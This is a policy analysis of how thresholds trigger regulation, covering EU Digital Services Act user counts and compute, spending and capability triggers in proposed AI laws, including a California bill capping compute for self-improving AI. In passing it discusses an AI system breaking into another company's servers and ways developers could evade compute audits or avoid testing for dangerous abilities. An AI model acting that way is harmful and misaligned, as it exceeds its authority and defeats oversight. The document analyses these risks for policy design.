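Designation can be slow even when nobody disputes the number of users. Meta disclosed in February 2025 that WhatsApp's public channels, which count separately from private messages, had about 46.8 million users in the second half of 2024, according to The Star's *WhatsApp faces tougher EU rules as users top 45 million* (2025). The Commission designated the service in January 2026 (*Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026). WhatsApp then had four months to comply, so the duties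 began about 15 months after Meta's disclosure.

The Commission also took months to designate ChatGPT. OpenAI had reported about 120 million users of its search feature for the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine on August 31, 2026, along with the platforms Reddit and Roblox. All three have until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's duties under this law depend on how many people use it, so they would apply even if every model behind it had been trained with less than 10^25 operations.

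### Who counts as a user

The European Commission may set a standard method for counting users but has not done so, and in February 2026 it gave the task a lower priority (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*). Companies therefore choose their own methods, and the choice can matter more than the number of users. The Commission's list of designated services gives LinkedIn 45.2 million logged-in users, just above the threshold, and 132.5 million visits from people who were not logged in.

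The German online shop Zalando has fought over this since 2023. More than 83 million people a month visited its site, but Zalando sells many of the products itself, and the law covers only what other sellers offer there. Based on the value of those sellers' sales, the company estimated that only about 30 million people should count.

The EU's General Court rejected that argument in September 2025. Visitors can see other sellers' products without buying them, and Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen them. The Commission was therefore entitled to count all visitors, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025). This puts the burden of uncertainty on the company, which is sensible because only the company can collect better data. Zalando's appeal against this ruling was still pending in October 2026. The Commission's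 list now gives 74.5 million users for Zalando's own shop and 26.8 million for other sellers' products.

The court also held that the law was clear enough without a standard method for counting users. The law firm A&L Goodbody explains in *Zalando v Commission* (2025) that a company must choose a reliable method that does not underestimate its number of users, and that the resulting figures are not necessarily comparable.

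A week later, the same court annulled the supervision fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), the fees are proportional to user numbers and capped at 0.05 per cent of a company's worldwide net income. A company with a low count can thus save money as well as avoid duties.

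Other challenges have failed so far. Amazon lost in the General Court and has appealed. The adult site Stripchat lost on October 14, 2026 (InfoEUROPA, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión*, 2026), even though the Commission had already ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025 because the site had too few users.

### Telegram, just below the line

Telegram, a messaging service with large public channels, said in February 2024 that it had 41 million monthly users in the EU, 9 per cent below the threshold. Euronews' *Telegram still doesn't meet large platform requirements under DSA* (2024) reports that Telegram's Belgian regulator admitted the number could vary with the counting method. EU officials doubted the figure, and the Commission examined how Telegram had reached it, according to heise online's *EU examines stricter classification of Telegram*.

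Telegram has since become less precise. Its *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* says only that the relevant services had "significantly fewer than 45 million" users as of August 2025. It describes the parts of Telegram that might count as a platform as "non-essential elements", which excludes private chats. Excluding them is legitimate, since WhatsApp's private messages do not count either, but readers cannot tell which parts Telegram counted.

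The Commission does not have to accept such a figure. According to the list, it determined for itself that Pornhub had more than 45 million users. But Telegram was still not on the list in November 2026, so either its count is right or the Commission lacks the evidence to overturn it.

The Commission cannot designate Telegram for being dangerous, because Article 33 allows designation only if a service has at least 45 million users. People used Telegram to organise anti-immigrant riots in Britain in 2024 (Euronews, 2025), but such use does not affect whether the service meets the threshold. The Act's basic rules still apply to Telegram, and Belgium enforces them, but the service does not have to assess its risks or pay for an audit. French prosecutors have investigated its chief executive, Pavel Durov, under ordinary criminal law, which has no user threshold.

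### Reaching a dangerous case below the line

The table compares the three systems on whether officials can act when something below the line turns out to be dangerous.

| System | Can officials reach a case below the line? | Cost | Failure that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global banks | Yes, through supervisory judgement | Detailed reports from every bank in the sample; about two years from data to surcharge | Year-end shrinking; no measure of how likely a bank is to fail |
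| Chemical sites | Only if they had reason to believe the site was really above it | About 240 posts in 2013; years of waiting for plan reviews | Unchecked reports; loss of all authority at once |
| Online platforms | No, but they can reject a company's count | Court cases since 2023; up to 15 months from a published count to the duties | Figures that are hard to compare; harmful platforms with fewer users |

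The chemical programme did better than its place in the table suggests. Officials could not regulate a site for holding less than the listed quantity, but the quantities were so low that officials had released more than nine in ten of the sites that reported. A dangerous case is more likely to exceed a low threshold, and officials can then concentrate on judging the cases they see. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, sets a high threshold and gives officials no discretion below it.

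To use their discretion over cases below a threshold, regulators also need information about those cases. The Basel Committee collects full data from more than 70 banks, fewer than half of which reach the threshold score of 130, so supervisors can recognise an unusual bank that the formula has missed. The European Commission has a similar power to designate AI models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, but it has no comparable data.

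A strict number also doesn't keep regulators out of court. The Digital Services Act leaves the Commission almost no room to decide which platforms are dangerous, yet companies have spent more than three years arguing about how to count users. If the Commission had designated platforms by judgement, companies could have disputed that too, but the dispute would at least have been about harm.

A mistake also has larger consequences in some systems than in others. If the Basel Committee puts a bank one band too low, the bank usually holds half a percentage point less capital and keeps its other duties. A chemical site that American officials wrongly released was freed from all the stricter duties, as is a platform whose count the European Commission wrongly accepts. Replacing a number with an official's decision does not prevent correlated failure if all the duties depend on that one decision.

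## Proposals for separating the triggers in AI law

Most proposals for fixing the 10^26 threshold would replace it with a better test or keep it up to date. Fewer would give each duty its own trigger, although only that would prevent a developer missed by one test from escaping every duty.

### Covering the developer instead of the model

An entity-based trigger depends on a feature of the developer, such as its research spending, instead of on one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for one in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The FRONTIER Act's spending test is easier to meet because it adds up three years of spending. A developer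 that spent $400 million a year would pass $1 billion under the bill but not under the paper's wording, though the bill also requires a model above 10^26 operations.

Under a spending trigger, Anthropic could not escape the law's coverage by training more efficiently. The law could also address dangers that no single model creates. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a powerful AI agent that has no secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the agent could use the other model's knowledge. They also mention the risks that a foreign government could steal algorithmic secrets and that employees might sabotage safety systems.

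Regulators would no longer have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and report major decisions in between. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because frontier companies change more slowly than their models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to count related companies together, and that so few firms are near the frontier that such a scheme would be obvious. The second is that if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, a spending threshold would miss the developers of those models. They admit that they have no very good answer to this. Ball now works at OpenAI, which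 the proposal would cover.

The trigger also keeps all of the law's duties tied to one threshold, so a developer that spent $950 million would have none of them. Companies could argue about which salaries and experiments count as general-purpose AI research, much as they argue about which operations count as training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a compromise in which training one model above 10^26 operations would bring all of a developer's risky activities under the rules. California's July 2025 version of SB 53 worked partly like this. It could have covered the smaller Claude models that McCandlish described if Anthropic had also trained a model above the threshold.

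### Keeping the definition current

Requiring regular review of a threshold does not necessarily give the reviewers power to change it. SB 53 requires officials to send the legislature advice every year, while the European Commission can amend its threshold itself. Michelle Lopes Maldonado draws this contrast in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank.

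The speed of changing a threshold matters because efficiency keeps improving while legislators debate. Suppose officials find that a threshold should be 3 × 10^25, and the new number takes effect two years later. If efficiency triples every year, the right number by then would be about 3.3 × 10^24, so the new threshold would be nine times too high. If a regulator could make the change in six months, it would be only 1.7 times too high.

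The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with companies, and update it regularly. The think tank mainly worries that a fixed compute threshold will cover too many developers, since Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. It calls the cost to developers of harmless models a "compliance tax". It also acknowledges that distillation and better training methods allow risky models to stay below the threshold.

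This proposal would reduce drift but probably increase coupling. If every state and federal law adopted CAISI's definition, a dangerous ability that CAISI overlooked would be missing from all of them. New York has already given up some protection for the sake of uniformity. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but legislators removed that provision in March 2026 when they adopted California's wording.

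Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that capability triggers give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. This is a serious problem when the trigger decides whether the law applies at all. It is less serious if developers already have to test because of another trigger, such as spending or compute, and the results decide only which further duties apply.

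Congress would also have to give a federal agency clear authority to change the definition. According to the Institute for Law & AI, American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect Congress to explicitly authorise decisions of major economic or political importance.

### Rules for the five fastest developers

California's latest proposal avoids a fixed number. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on December 7, 2026, the first day of the legislative session, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. It is still only a bill. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the companies it covers would have to:

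- publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much computing power goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities
- have independent evaluators verify those reports
- keep the share of computing power they devote to self-improvement below a cap
- wait before using a new model internally to train others.

The state's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them. The cost of the independent evaluation is still undecided.

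The bill follows California's November report, which called for giving the state the power to cap self-improvement (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). A package presented the same day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and plans for emergency shutdown (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

A rule for the five fastest developers cannot grow to cover hundreds of companies, and cheaper computing does not make it obsolete. But it covers five companies whether two or ten are dangerous. If a new company enters the top five, another drops out even if it is no safer than before. The rule's coverage also depends on how the state measures speed. If the state used training compute, an efficient developer could fall to sixth place, and all four requirements would stop applying to it at once.

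The cap limits the share of a company's computing power that can go to self-improvement, so the amount allowed rises with the company's total. Under a 20 per cent cap, a company with 1 million chips could use 200,000 of them this way. If it bought another million to serve customers, it could use 400,000. The Office of Emergency Services could lower the cap each quarter to compensate, but it would need reliable figures.

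Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how companies could produce such figures for a broader category, research that improves capabilities. A company would log every job its chips run, convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one of their examples, capabilities research uses 64 per cent of a company's computing power and serving customers about 20 per cent.

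Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic method. The company might label capabilities research as safety work or do the research on computers outside the audit. They argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That may be accurate enough to enforce a large cut in capabilities research, but not to tell whether a company is one percentage point above its cap.

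The bill's fate may also depend on federal law. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked many new state duties, but Hashim and colleagues describe the version released in November as a "federal floor", which normally lets states go further. The November version also adds self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

### Combining tests with AND and OR

A second test narrows a law that applies only when both tests are met, and widens one that applies when either is met. A developer can escape the first kind of law by staying below either threshold, as Nvidia did with the A800, but must stay below both to escape the second. Most of SB 53's requirements depend on both tests, applying only to the most compute-intensive models of the largest companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Some observers worry that these thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", according to Brookings'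 *What is California's AI safety law*.

This example uses four imaginary developers. Alder is a leading company. Birch is less than a third of Alder's size but trains models very efficiently. Cedar is a startup that has spent heavily on an ordinary model, and Dogwood is a small firm whose specialised model could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Largest training run | Dangerous ability |
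|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $10 billion | $8 billion | 4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Birch | $3 billion | $2 billion | 5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Cedar | $50 million | $600 million | 2 × 10^26 | No |
| Dogwood | $20 million | $40 million | 3 × 10^24 | Yes |

The next table shows whom different triggers would cover.

| Trigger | Developers covered |
|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 AND revenue above $500 million | Alder |
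| Compute above 10^26 | Alder, Cedar |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Alder, Birch |
| At least two of: compute above 10^26, revenue above $500 million, research spending above $500 million | Alder, Birch, Cedar |
| Compute above 10^26 OR dangerous ability OR designation | All four, if someone finds out what Birch's and Dogwood's models can do |

The AND rule misses two of the three dangerous developers. It exempts Cedar, as legislators wanted from a revenue test, but it would also have exempted Cedar if Cedar's model had been dangerous. Only the last trigger can cover Dogwood, but Dogwood may never test for the ability, and officials cannot designate a model they don't know about.

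A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, takes a middle course. It would cover companies that control AI systems with frontier capabilities and also meet a size test. A company would meet the size test by exceeding at least two of six thresholds: a valuation of $10 billion, $1 billion in capital raised for AI, $500 million in yearly research spending, $500 million in yearly AI revenue, 10^26 operations, or 500 AI employees. Alder, Birch and Cedar would all meet the size test, but Cedar might be exempt because its model is ordinary.

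A simple calculation shows the advantage of covering only developers who meet at least two of several tests. Suppose there are 10 dangerous developers and 100 harmless ones. Each of three tests misses 20 per cent of the dangerous developers and wrongly covers 20 per cent of the harmless ones, and the errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous developers missed | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|
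| Exceed all three | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| Exceed at least two | 1.0 | 10.4 |
| Exceed any one | 0.1 | 48.8 |

Real tests would do worse because their errors overlap. Revenue, research spending, valuation and compute all measure size, and Dogwood is small by all four. A fifth measure of size would help much less than one test of what the model can do.

The right rule also depends on how heavily a duty would burden a harmless developer. Requiring a short notice from 49 companies by mistake would be a minor nuisance, but ordering them to halt development would do serious harm. Legislators could therefore apply light duties to developers that meet any one of the tests, and severe duties only to those that meet all of them. SB 53 does a little of this by adding its revenue test only to the heavier duties, but the lighter ones still depend on compute alone.

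### A trigger for each duty

Duties that differ in cost and purpose can also have different triggers. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft of the California report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) praised the draft for recognising that different policies need different criteria for inclusion. They were comparing whole policies, such as those on algorithmic discrimination and those on frontier models, but the same reasoning applies to the duties within one law.

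Regulators could require developers to file a notice before any training run above a low compute threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations. Going by Heim and Koessler's cost estimates, the computing for a run of that size cost about $700,000 in 2024, so even small firms would have to file, and the form should be short. Developers could report the planned compute, the data centre, and whether the model will learn from a larger one (distillation). Compute suits this duty because the developer knows it in advance. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that compute is directly related to the underlying hardware, so regulators could coordinate these rules with rules for data centres.

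**Security.** How well a developer must protect its weights should depend on what a thief could do with them. A stolen model that is no better than one anybody can download adds little danger, and published weights need no protection from theft. Nobody can measure the harm before training ends, so basic precautions should start with the notice. Stronger ones could follow when forecasts or early tests suggest a dangerous ability. Algorithmic secrets also need protection, but they do not belong to any one model, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger fits them better.

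Every developer that files a notice could run a few inexpensive screening tests, and only models that come close to a dangerous ability would need a full evaluation. Filing the notice would trigger the screening, so a developer could not skip it to avoid finding such an ability. The full evaluation should focus on that ability. As Rep. Whitesides describes it, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have federal evaluators test directly whether a model can do AI research on its own. They could also ask developers for internal figures on how much of this work AI does without human review, which a test score would not show.

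**Incident reporting.** A duty to report an incident should depend on what happened. If an AI system breaks into another company's servers, the government needs to know about it whether the model took 10^25 operations to train or 10^27. A bill described in Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve evidence, including the model's weights. The November 2026 Carnegie report, to which Ziosi contributed, also calls on California to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

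An event-based duty works only if the law lists the right events. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident would probably have excluded the Hugging Face attack at any level of compute. Legislators would need to add unauthorised access to outside systems, and perhaps the theft of weights, without requiring an injury.

**Export control.** A licence should depend on what a foreign buyer would gain beyond what it can already get. The withdrawn export rule partly did this by exempting models weaker than the best published one. More recently, according to Lieu, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. That reason doesn't depend on training compute, so it would apply equally to a model with the same abilities trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

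The table shows how these triggers apply to the four developers, assuming that the screening tests work and that Cedar's model is no better than published ones.

| Duty | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and basic security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger security | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full evaluation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Incident report | After an incident | After an incident | After an incident | After an incident |
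| Export licence for the weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Three of these duties still depend largely on the screening tests. If the tests missed Dogwood's ability, it would escape stronger security, full evaluation and export control at once. Dogwood would still have to notify the government and report any incident, neither of which SB 53 would require of it. Regulators could reduce this shared dependence by using different evidence for different duties, such as forecasts for security and outside experts' judgement for export licences.

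### The costs of separate triggers

Separate triggers make the law harder to follow, because a developer would have to know its compute total, its test results, what counts as an incident and what foreign buyers can already obtain. If each agency also had its own forms and definitions, the extra work could cancel much of the benefit, as in the earlier example of firms that must build a new compliance system at every threshold. One shared record for each model would help, because the developer would fill it in once and agencies would use it for different decisions.

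Definitions already conflict, even though no one has tried to separate the triggers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that frontier AI rules differ in which companies and models they cover. Reporting deadlines also differ. New York's is 72 hours, while California's depend on the severity of the incident. Legislators could agree on how to count operations and describe incidents while giving each duty its own trigger.

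Separate triggers can also leave gaps, as in the earlier example of a theft that a developer had to report but had no duty to prevent. Requiring basic security from the same point as the notice closes that gap, though it ties the two rules together slightly. This seems a good trade, because both duties cost little and begin at a low threshold. A gap remains between basic and stronger security, because a model may be more dangerous than its developer predicted and thieves may steal it before tests reveal the danger.

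Judging harm, capability or a buyer's gain also gives officials more discretion than checking a number does, and politicians can influence how they use it. Hashim and colleagues call the current federal executive "capricious" and think it would be unwise to rely on it to prevent a catastrophe. The H20 chip supports their caution, since its export status changed several times in a year while the chip stayed the same. The law could require officials to publish their reasons and let developers seek a reassessment, as they can in Europe after six months. But a government that must justify every restriction will act more slowly against a dangerous model.

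Few people know enough to make these judgements, which also makes it hard for a regulator to find independent experts. Several contributors to the November Carnegie report have since changed jobs. One now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, and another works at Anthropic. Such moves do not make their advice wrong, but a regulator that relies on a small group of experts will often hire from the companies it judges or lose staff to them.

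The hardest objection to answer is that matched triggers would burden small developers. A revenue test would exempt Dogwood, with its $20 million in revenue, from every rule, whereas matched triggers would make it protect its model's weights against capable thieves. Dogwood could store the weights with a cloud company that already has strong security, or the government could pay part of the cost of protecting them. If neither is possible, legislators have to choose between a rule that might stop Dogwood from developing its model and an exemption for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.
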